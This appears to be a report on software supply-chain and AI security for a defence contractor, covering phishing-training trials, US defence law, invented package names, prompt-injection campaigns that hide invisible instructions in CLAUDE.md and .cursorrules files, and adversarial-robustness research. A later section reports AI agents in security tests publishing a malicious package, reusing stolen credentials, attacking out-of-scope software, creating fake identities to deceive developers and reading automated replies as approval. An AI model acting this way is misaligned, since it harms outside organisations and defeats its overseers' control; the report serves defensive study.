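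Training can achieve only a limited amount for models and data because there are few solutions to teach. Developers mentioned nearly as many solutions as problems for outside tools, but only one solution for every 13 problems with data. An instructor can teach developers to upgrade a vulnerable package, but there is no equally standard way to clean a poisoned dataset. The six data solutions in the sample were about keeping data confidential, which would not help with poisoning.

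These counts cover only problems that developers noticed and chose to discuss. A backdoor that worked as intended would not appear, so the low count for data is not evidence that datasets are safe. The mix of problems is also uncertain, because almost half of the sample came from Hugging Face, which supplied less than 3% of the posts the classifier found. About 13% of the posts the classifier picked for the sample were not about security. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to closed systems, and a defence contractor's internal discussions could be quite different.

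### Training duties in US law

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy, took effect on 18 December 2025 and includes two training requirements. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Pentagon to have an AI security policy that includes training its workforce to find and reduce weaknesses specific to AI. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gives the Pentagon one year from enactment to add AI to the mandatory cybersecurity training for military personnel and civilian employees.

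Neither of these duties clearly applies to the engineers at the drone contractor, who work for a private company. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) could apply to them. It requires a security framework, which the Pentagon must then write into its purchasing rules for companies that develop or host its AI. The framework must cover training in "artificial intelligence security awareness", AI-specific threats and continuing professional education. It must also address risks "posed to and by the workforce", including insider threats. Section 1514 adds a cybersecurity education programme with universities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

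New Zealand's NCSC and its partners go further by advising organisations to educate everyone who develops, deploys, uses or maintains an AI system. That would include the analysts who watch the drone detector's output, who may be the first to see it miss a truck.

The law does not set a number of training hours or require proof that training changes what people do. Section 1513 does call for metrics of the framework's effectiveness. The Pentagon could satisfy that by counting completed courses, but it would learn more by measuring how quickly contractors revoke a leaked key.

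### What field trials of training found

The most careful of the large trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a US health system, in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed ten simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. The health system randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. Employees who clicked on a link saw a lesson, or an error page if they were in the control group.

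Employees in the training groups clicked less often, but the average difference across the ten emails was only 1.7 percentage points, or about 120 clicks per 1,000 emails with training and 138 without. Which email they received mattered much more. In the control group, a request to update an Outlook password fooled 1.6% of recipients, while a supposed change to the vacation policy fooled 31%.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and the employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed several static lessons were more likely to click again.

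Ho and colleagues also looked at the annual security course, which is closer to what section 1515 requires. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because nearly everyone had taken the course, so there was no untrained group to compare against. A lasting benefit would produce the same result, but earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that gains on security quizzes disappear within about five months, which makes a lasting benefit unlikely.

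Other trials are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and concluded that lessons shown after a click, as companies usually deliver them, were ineffective and could backfire. A later and smaller study by some of the same researchers, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement. However, Ho and colleagues point out that employees who got only an email warning of consequences did just as well as those who got lessons, so the benefit may have come from the reminder. Rozema and Davis, in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025), tested training on 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm and also found it ineffective.

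*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that a lesson's content matters. Among 19,341 university employees studied over 17 campaigns, someone who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for someone who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click and the lesson together raised the chance by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase largely vanished when the lesson addressed the emotion or mental shortcut that the email exploited, or urged people to report suspicious messages. Everyone who clicked saw some lesson, so the study can't show how people would have behaved without one.

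### Clicks and reports in a team of ten

A small reduction in clicks helps even less when the attacker needs only one. If ten engineers receive the same phishing email and click independently at the average rates from the San Diego study, the chance that at least one clicks is 77% without training and 72% with it.

The same arithmetic can help the defender, who may need only one report. In a 2026 test on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, 7.2% clicked and 16.8% reported the message (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Phish Out of Water*). If ten engineers reported at that rate, the chance of at least one report would be about 84%. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, only 5.6% reported, which would lower the chance to 44%. *Phishing in Organizations* found that pooling employees' reports worked well and created little extra work, so teaching people to report may be a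 better use of an hour than teaching them to spot fakes. If a report arrives after someone has clicked, it can limit the damage but not prevent it.

### What studies of developers add

Phishing trials mostly test hospital, university and office staff. An engineer choosing a pretrained model can usually take time to think, look things up and ask a colleague to review the choice, so training could plausibly help more with that kind of decision. The trial results carry over better to developers in a hurry, such as one who gets an urgent request to approve a release or is tempted to switch off a check because a build is broken. They apply most directly to phishing attacks on maintainers' passwords, which is the situation the trials tested.

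The low engagement probably carries over to developers too. A security course competes for attention with their main job of making the system work, just as it competes with the main job of hospital staff.

Security knowledge alone has had mixed results in studies of programmers. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) reports that, among 20 students given a password-storage task in a laboratory, understanding the security concepts did not always lead to secure code. In a follow-up, years of experience with the programming language made no significant difference. None of the engineers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) put security requirements in their first prompt to an AI coding tool, even those who had just explained the relevant dangers.

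Other studies suggest that timing and motivation matter. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) studied developers reviewing code that checked its input improperly, and suggests that it helps to prompt reviewers and to teach concrete attack scenarios. A lesson for AI engineers could therefore walk through the theft of LiteLLM's keys instead of listing general principles. In *Security Incentivization* (2026), small payments improved the security of games written by undergraduates with no formal security training. The students may already have been able to write safer code and needed a reason to do so, though professionals on a defence contract might respond differently.

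There is also some evidence that developers learn from tools. In *Unintentional Security Flaws in Code* (2024), junior developers tried to secure ten short functions, used a vulnerability-finding program on five other pieces of code, and then tried the original ten again without help. They improved, most of all on simple and common mistakes such as missing input checks. Part of the improvement could have come from seeing the same ten functions twice, and the test doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

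Surveys are weaker evidence. *Is Secure Coding Education in the Industry Needed?* (Espinha Gasiba and Lechner, 2021) surveyed more than 190 industrial developers about secure coding guidelines and concluded that the industry needs more education. Such a survey can reveal gaps in what developers know, but it can't show that a course would close them or lead to safer software. None of these studies tested whether training makes developers better at spotting a malicious package or a poisoned dataset.

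### Safe defaults and the people who override them

Critics of awareness training would rather make the safe choice automatic. After the San Diego trial, the researchers recommended two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website, according to HR Dive. Such a password manager will not fill in a password on a fake site, even if the email fooled the user. For the drone contractor, the equivalents are a lockfile that the build enforces, a loader that rejects pickle files and tokens that expire in minutes. These measures protect people whether or not they took the course.

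The history of malicious model files supports this view. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) recounts that a year after researchers disclosed about 100 such files on Hugging Face, others that exploited the same weakness were still turning up there. Developers who forgot the warning remained exposed, but a loader that blocks the code would protect them anyway. Even a written default can help. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) found that adding one fixed paragraph of security requirements to the instructions for AI coding tools cut the flaws reported in 400 generated applications by about a third.

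Someone still has to choose the defaults, set them up and decide when to make an exception. LiteLLM, for example, relaxed its office-laptop rule days before the October attack. The company may have understood the risk and judged it worth taking, but the enforced check protected it only while the people in charge kept the check on.

Developers are more tempted to make exceptions to checks that raise false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers complained about scanners that flagged harmless model files and about a malicious-prompt detector that simple misspellings could fool. After dismissing ten false alarms, a developer is likely to dismiss the next alarm even if it is real. Trusting the scanner completely is also risky, because the developer will miss whatever it misses. Security claims in documentation can mislead developers too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning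 Models* (2025) surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that these claims strongly influenced how safe people felt, which the paper described as worrying.

Both arguments can be right about different people. Most of the contractor's staff never configure a build pipeline, and the trials favour giving them enforced checks, a short reminder and an easy way to report something odd. The few who can change the pipeline, grant access or approve an exception need to understand how the attacks work, because a mistake by one of them can switch off the protection for everybody else. A yearly video is probably too little for them. The contractor could have them rehearse the response to a leaked key, from discovery to revocation. It could also require a second person to approve each exception, and set a date when the exception expires and the check comes back on.

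## What changes when AI tools write code and choose packages?

AI coding tools add three weaknesses to those human developers already have. A tool may name a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can then register that name. The tool may also treat text inside a package as an instruction, and it may produce code faster than people can review it. Coding agents are more exposed than tools that only suggest code, because they install packages and run commands without waiting for a developer to copy anything.

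Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports figures from Bloom Security, the firm that disclosed the npm flaw. AI agents already install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and the number can approach 350 on a developer's machine, before counting dependencies. Bloom is a vendor with an interest in reporting large numbers, and its figures are not quite consistent. It also reports two to three direct installs a day on developers' machines, which is only 60 to 90 a month unless it means two to three per agent.

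### Names that the model made up

A language model writes code by predicting likely text, and an invented package name can be as likely as a real one. Suppose an engineer on the drone detector asks for code to cut aerial photographs into tiles, and the answer includes a command to install a package that doesn't exist. Normally the command fails and she looks for the right name. If an attacker has already registered the name, the command succeeds and the attacker's code runs on her machine. Researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker only has to ask popular models for code, note the package names they invent and upload packages under those names. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

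Spracklen and colleagues made the original measurement, which covered 576,000 code samples and 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, invented names made up 5.2% of package mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The team collected 205,474 different invented names.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study on five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. In April 2026, each model answered the same set of about 40,000 programming questions once, giving 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. These rates are about the same as those of the commercial models of 2024, and the open model, DeepSeek, has caught up with the others.

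This measurement is easy to get wrong. Churilov first compared the names with old package lists, which missed anything registered since. The early versions also counted some correct code as mistaken, because a package and its module can have different names (Python programmers install Pillow but import PIL). Checking every name against the live registries lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

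All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could target users of models from four companies. Registry rules may block some of these names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which ran prompts from real chatbot conversations through newer models, found mostly one-off mistakes. Both findings can be true if shared names are a small part of the total, as they were in 2024, when 81% of the invented names each came from only one model.

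A list of these names was accidentally public for six months, which let Churilov estimate how often someone registers them. About 1% were registered in that time, and the rate was the same for names that had never been public. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed, and someone registered one invented name with malware after the tests.

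For the drone contractor, 1,000 answers would include about 30 with an invented package name. If 1% of those names had since been registered, the contractor would expect to install about 0.3 such packages, which might be harmless. This estimate assumes that common invented names are no more likely to be registered than rare ones, which is probably too optimistic. It also assumes that attackers aren't targeting this contractor. A targeted attacker could ask the models about drone imagery and register the invented names they return. Churilov estimates that a sweep the size of the whole study would cost about $1,160 in model fees.

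The study could overstate or understate how often models give wrong package names. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and none of the five models tested is among the newest. The models also gave single answers, whereas an agent can search for the correct name after an install fails. On the other hand, the questions date from the 2024 study, so newer models may have been trained on them.

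Smaller models do much worse at choosing packages. This matters to defence developers, who may have to run a model on their own machines because they can't send sensitive code to an outside service. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions from local coding models, or 22%. About half of the flagged packages didn't exist. The rest were on PyPI and had details that the classifier treated as suspicious, but at least one was a genuine Mozilla project.

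*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested ways to stop eight models from naming packages that don't exist. Without a defence, 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. Retrieving relevant information for the model before it answered lowered the rate to 11.5%, but one method that changed how the model picks each word raised it to 32.3%.

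*PackMonitor* (2026) goes further by blocking, as the model writes, any package name that isn't on a list of real packages. This stops the model from using invented names, but it doesn't stop slopsquatting, because the attacker's package is real once it is in the registry. A list of packages that the contractor has approved would work better. An enforced lockfile gives much the same protection if the agent can't edit it.

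### Packages written for agents to find

A real package can also mislead a coding agent. The model receives the developer's request and the contents of any files it opens as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. A sentence in a package's documentation can therefore make the agent follow an instruction the developer never gave, or make it much more likely to choose that package.

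Advertising seems to have been enough in PromptMink, a campaign that the security firm ReversingLabs named and investigated. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) traces it to a program that trades cryptocurrency by itself. On 28 February 2026, a commit (a saved set of changes) added the package @solana-launchpad/sdk to the program. The commit lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. The package contained no malware of its own, but it depended on @validate-sdk/v2, which posed as a data-checking tool and stole secrets.

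Separating the bait from the malware helped the attackers survive discovery. When npm removed an earlier malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published identical code as @validate-sdk/v2 the same day and pointed the bait to it, so the bait kept whatever reputation it had built. Over seven months, ReversingLabs found more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Early versions took settings files, which often contain keys. By late March 2026 the malware was also copying whole projects, so an affected defence contractor would lose its system's source code as well as its passwords.

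The commit and the malware are documented, but the rest is less certain. A co-author line shows that Claude helped to write the commit, but not whether Claude or the developer chose the package. Pezo suspects that coding agents were the real targets because the descriptions promote how well the packages work and because, in one other case, a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, described using the same bait. Pezo also suggests that the packages fooled agents more often than people, but two cases can't show that. The link to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, is also unproven. It is based on the choice of targets, the design of the servers and the attackers' persistence, which another group could share. ReversingLabs also has a commercial interest, since it sells a scanner for coding agents.

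Pezo argues that attackers can run the same public model an engineer uses and rewrite a package's description until the model recommends it, whereas they can't test a deception on the engineer beforehand. This argument is convincing even if the attribution is wrong.

Waiting a week before installing new versions would have done little to protect a contractor here. @validate-sdk/v2 had been on npm for almost five months when the commit added it, and its older versions also stole secrets. ReversingLabs says it had been detecting the package since October, so a check against a malware database might have blocked it.

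The TrapDoor campaign of May 2026 used hidden instructions. Attackers spread at least 34 malicious packages across npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the Rust registry, according to The Hacker News (2026). It quotes the security firm Socket as saying that the attackers targeted cryptocurrency and AI developers and looked for SSH keys, cloud credentials and wallets. The Hacker News dates the first activity to 22 May, but Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* dates it to 19 May, based on the firm's own analysis of the packages.

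Phoenix Security also found that the npm packages had code in common that wrote files named CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules. Coding tools read such files as standing instructions from the developer. The attackers hid their instructions with zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen but still reach the model. Deleting the package would leave these files in place, and a developer who committed them to a shared repository would pass them on to her colleagues.

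The files are good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but they don't show that any assistant followed the instructions, which would depend on the tool and the model. A person reading the file would not see them, but a simple script can search every file for zero-width characters before an agent reads it.

### Flaws in the code itself

AI-written code can be insecure even without an attacker in the supply chain. In an early test of GitHub Copilot, Pearce and colleagues found security flaws in about 40% of 1,689 generated programs. They chose situations where well-known mistakes are likely, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary work, and the model Copilot used then is long out of date. The flaws also depend partly on the request, but in the 2026 experiment, about two thirds of the reported flaws remained even when the prompt included a fixed paragraph of security requirements.

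An accidental flaw is harmless until an adversary finds it, and finding it is getting easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had AI models attack a simulated, well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Still, a contractor can no longer assume that attackers will lack the patience to find an obscure mistake in the detector's software.

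### Agents as attackers

AI agents have also attacked supply chains, by accident in tests meant to be sealed off and repeatedly in simulations. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

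Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Anthropic considers the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), though it concedes that Mythos 5's conduct fell short. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

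In an incident of its own that summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). IT Brief UK reports that AISI is responding by tightening internet access in its cyber tests and adding real-time monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions.

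AISI then built simulations to measure how often such behaviour occurs. It gave models a security test with a defined scope and counted the runs in which they completed a supply-chain attack on software outside that scope. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* recounts similar behaviour in earlier independent tests, which OpenAI described in the model's system card.

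The drone contractor can't use the 29.2% figure to estimate how often an agent that writes its code would attack someone. AISI had switched off the classifiers with which OpenAI normally blocks such activity, the task was a security test, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The contractor can learn more from how Astra handled permission. Astra often asked before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A pipeline that answers an agent's requests automatically can therefore record many approvals that no person gave.

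### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's answer is paragraph 3.6 of Instruction 8430.01, DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September 2026. It encourages developers to use AI, under these conditions:

- Developers remain fully accountable for AI-generated code, which counts as "unverified input". A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions.
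- All AI-generated code goes through the same or similar review and testing as code written by hand.
- Developers may put non-public code and documents only into AI services that run on the Pentagon's own information systems and have its approval.
- For the Pentagon's proprietary software, they may use only AI tools that it has formally authorised. The supplier must guarantee by contract that it won't share government data or use it to train outside models, and the Pentagon must be able to audit how people use the tool.
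- Each project records the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test software, much as an SBOM records components.
- Appropriate members of development teams receive training on common flaws in AI-generated code, on prompts that produce safer code, and on licensing risks.

For software that contains AI, such as the drone detector, the paragraph also requires measurable performance targets before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

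These rules deal best with flawed code. Paragraph 3.6 does not mention hidden instructions or packages that an AI tool has chosen. Other rules in the instruction require checks on third-party components, whoever picked them. But the minimum requirement for human approval covers only critical functions, and a new dependency may be a single line in a settings file that nobody considers critical. The PromptMink commit added such a dependency. The contractor could close this gap by treating every new package as a critical change.

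If someone discovered that a model had a backdoor or kept making the same mistake, a project's developers could see at once from the record of models whether they had used it. They might still not know which code the model had written, because the rule doesn't require them to record that.

The instruction also exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or use. If the drone detector began as a research prototype, its developers might have to work out years later which models had written it. Keeping the record from the start would save them that trouble.

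The restriction on outside services protects secrets, but it could make invented packages more common if the approved tools ran smaller models.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Human review works only if the reviewers have time to do it. Suppose the drone contractor's developers write 1,000 lines of code a day, and two reviewers can each carefully read 200 lines an hour for three hours a day. Together they can review 1,200 lines a day, so they keep up. If AI tools triple the output to 3,000 lines, the backlog grows by 1,800 lines a day. After 20 working days it reaches 36,000 lines, or 30 days of reviewing.

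The reviewers could clear each day's code by reading 2.5 times as fast, but they would miss more flaws. Suppose the code has one serious flaw per 1,000 lines, and reviewers catch 60% of flaws when they read carefully and 30% when they rush. Before the AI tools, 0.4 flaws a day got through. Now 2.1 do, about five times as many, even though the AI-written code has no more flaws per line. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the volume of AI code matters as well as its quality.

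Checking packages takes time too. If a developer's agents really install 350 a month and she spent 15 minutes checking each one, it would take her about 88 hours, more than half of her working month.

The Pentagon's focus on critical functions makes review more manageable. If a tenth of the contractor's code is critical, human reviewers must approve 300 lines a day, which leaves them time to sample the rest. Paragraph 3.6 requires an explicit review of the remaining code but doesn't require a person to do it, so automated review might be enough.

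Someone still has to decide correctly what is critical. The contractor also has to act faster than before when a flaw is found. In the Infosecurity Magazine article, Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. This conflicts with waiting a week before installing new versions, so the contractor would need a separate, faster process for security fixes, with a person checking that each fix is genuine.

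### What AI can do for the defender

The models that can find ways into networks can also look for flaws in their users' own code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is the developer's own claim, but AISI's tests on the simulated network support at least part of it. AISI has also used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. The contractor could run such a model on every change to the detector, including the thousands of lines its reviewers would never reach.

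How much an AI reviewer adds depends on whether it misses the same flaws as the human reviewers. If the humans miss 40% of flaws and the AI misses 30%, independently of each other, 12% get past both. If the humans also miss every flaw the AI misses, 30% get past both. The gain also shrinks if people read less carefully because they trust the tool.

Two AI models may overlap even more in what they miss. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, which shows that models from different companies can share a mistake, so one company's model may not catch another's errors when it checks code. Attackers can also test malware against a public model before they release it, and instructions hidden in the code may reach the reviewing model too. In PromptMink, the attackers moved their malware into compiled program files, which a language model can't easily read. An ordinary malware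 scanner may do better with these files.

Finding more flaws also creates more work, because each repair is a change that someone has to review. If an AI tool writes a repair that affects a critical function, paragraph 3.6 again requires a person to approve it.

Limits on what the agent can do still work when people can't review its code fast enough. The US National Security Agency and its allies recommend introducing agents gradually, and warn that a compromise does more damage when an agent has too much access, according to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance*. The drone contractor could run its coding agent in a sandbox that contains no publishing keys or drone images and connects only to a store of approved packages. In that sandbox, a command to install an invented package would fail even if an attacker had registered the name. An approved package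 that turned out to be malicious would have few secrets to steal and no way to send them out.

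## What makes AI research secure and trustworthy enough for defence?

"Trustworthy and secure AI research" can mean research on making AI reliable under attack, research whose results others can rely on, or research that its owners protect from theft and interference. A defence project needs all three. The contractor in the drone-image example might use a published method to stop painted patterns from fooling its vehicle detector. How far the contractor can rely on that method depends on how well its inventors tested it. An adversary who steals the finished detector can try patterns on it until one fools it despite the method.

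Research can have one of these qualities without the others. A team can study attacks carelessly, and a well-guarded laboratory can produce worthless results. Secrecy can even make results less reliable, because fewer people can check them.

### GARD and the search for general defences

In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) was worried about attacks such as an altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit. Most defences at the time worked only against the particular attacks they were designed for. GARD was supposed to produce defences against broad categories of attack, along with a theory of why models are vulnerable.

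Intel led one of the teams in DARPA's GARD programme with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and described the work as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the programme was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products:

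- Armory, a testbed for running repeatable tests of defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that began outside the programme.
- APRICOT, a dataset for testing how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes.
- A set of "test dummies" from Google, each representing a common approach to building a defence, for researchers to study.

APRICOT is closest to the drone contractor's problem. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, gave the example of a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

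Turek said in March 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and that DARPA had given some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. This is the funder's own assessment, and handing over tools doesn't show that any fielded system became harder to fool. The programme's budget documents attributed the brittleness of earlier defences partly to weak testing. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), GARD's manager said the public tools should help researchers avoid common mistakes. The testing tools may be GARD's most useful contribution, since contractors can use them to check defences from outside GARD.

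### SABER

DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or controlled physical settings. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The risks might be serious, or many attacks might fail in dust, bad light and constant movement.

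Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) identifies eight places where an attacker could target a system. They could alter the surroundings where it collects training data, manipulate its sensors, corrupt the link from sensor to database, or break into the database. They could also tamper with the model, degrade the data it receives in use, query it to extract information, or show it a trigger or patch. The red team can use hacking or jamming to get in, but only effects on the AI count.

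The first exercise targets a self-driving ground vehicle, which the red team tries to slow down. In the second, the team tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will get different amounts of information about its targets, and the experiments will include poisoned data pipelines. Generative AI and work to make the targets more robust are outside the scope, though the red team will share what it learns with the targets' developers.

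Bastian's presentation scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the θ weights add up to one. The programme aims to raise R by at least 20% between the first and third experiments of each exercise, and by 40% by the fourth.

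Suppose an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.88. If the team then cuts T to 0.2 without slowing the vehicle further, R rises by 23% to about 2.31, and the team meets the 20% target without doing more damage. Faster attacks matter in a war, but a buyer who wants to know how badly the vehicle can fail should ask for P separately. The presentation also lists the drone's mission failure rate as its performance under attack, which would lower the score when the drone fails more often. The intended figure is presumably the success rate under attack.

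DARPA awarded two SABER contracts in February 2026. According to HigherGov, Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4,699,075, and BAE Systems' is worth up to $3,888,370 over two years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) says more contracts may follow. If the programme's 24-month schedule started with these awards, the vehicle exercise would run until about March 2027 and the drone exercise until about the end of 2027.

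### Newer plans in the US and the UK

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for another DARPA-led programme on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping an AI system within set limits) and robustness against attack. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for security flaws in AI systems. The plan sets priorities but provides no funding.

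Section 224 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up at least one institute for defence AI research, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). That mandate is broader than security, so an institute could spend most of its money on making AI more capable. The same act requires a strategy for secure facilities and networks at selected universities, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology*. Such facilities would let academics work with military data that they can't keep on an ordinary campus network.

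The UK announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with initial funding of £8.22 million. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's science laboratory, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The government said it wanted to work with NATO allies and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The two SABER contracts total about $8.6 million, less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's $13.4 billion portfolio for AI and autonomous systems in a single year. This comparison excludes other security research, such as the TrojAI programme on backdoors and any classified work.

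### How a weak test makes a defence look strong

To test a defence against altered images, a researcher looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the model f wrong. In symbols, the researcher looks for the δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so testers measure accuracy against the attacks they ran, which gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If the drone detector finds 70% of trucks under one attack and none under another, its robust accuracy is zero.

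Most attacks find δ with the gradient, which tells them how L would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Some defences merely hide this information, a problem called gradient masking. For example, suppose the detector gives a truck the raw score z = 4 and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) ≈ 0.982.

With L = −log p, the gradient with respect to z is p − 1, or about −0.018, which is small but enough to guide an attack. If a defence multiplies every score by ten, z becomes 40. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers then rounds p to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes 0. The attack stops and the defence appears to work, but the detector makes the same decisions as before, because multiplying by ten never changes whether a score is above zero. An attacker who divides the scores by ten gets the gradient back.

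*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

A defence's reported results can show that its evaluation was flawed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so no model should recognise 40% of them. The attack must have been failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. The defence's inventors had cited the same results as "crucial evidence" that the robustness was genuine.

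### Four versions of Sabre

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) documents a particularly persistent problem with Sabre, a defence against altered inputs that is unrelated to DARPA's SABER. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the most selective security conferences, accepted the paper describing Sabre for 2024.

1. Carlini saw signs of gradient masking in the published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. After he fixed one line, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.
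2. Sabre's developers changed the defence and added a component that their paper had not described. The new version contained a second bug. Changing one more line brought its robust accuracy below the baseline.
3. After Carlini put his findings online, the developers changed the defence again. He disabled one line of code during the attack, and robust accuracy returned to 0%.
4. The developers undid many of their changes and added more new components. Carlini broke this version by putting a minus sign in front of one of the attack's settings.

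A contractor who had read only the conference paper would have had good reason to trust Sabre. Peer reviewers judge the argument and the reported results but seldom have time to rerun the code. Sabre's reported results were wrong because the tests could not find attacks that existed.

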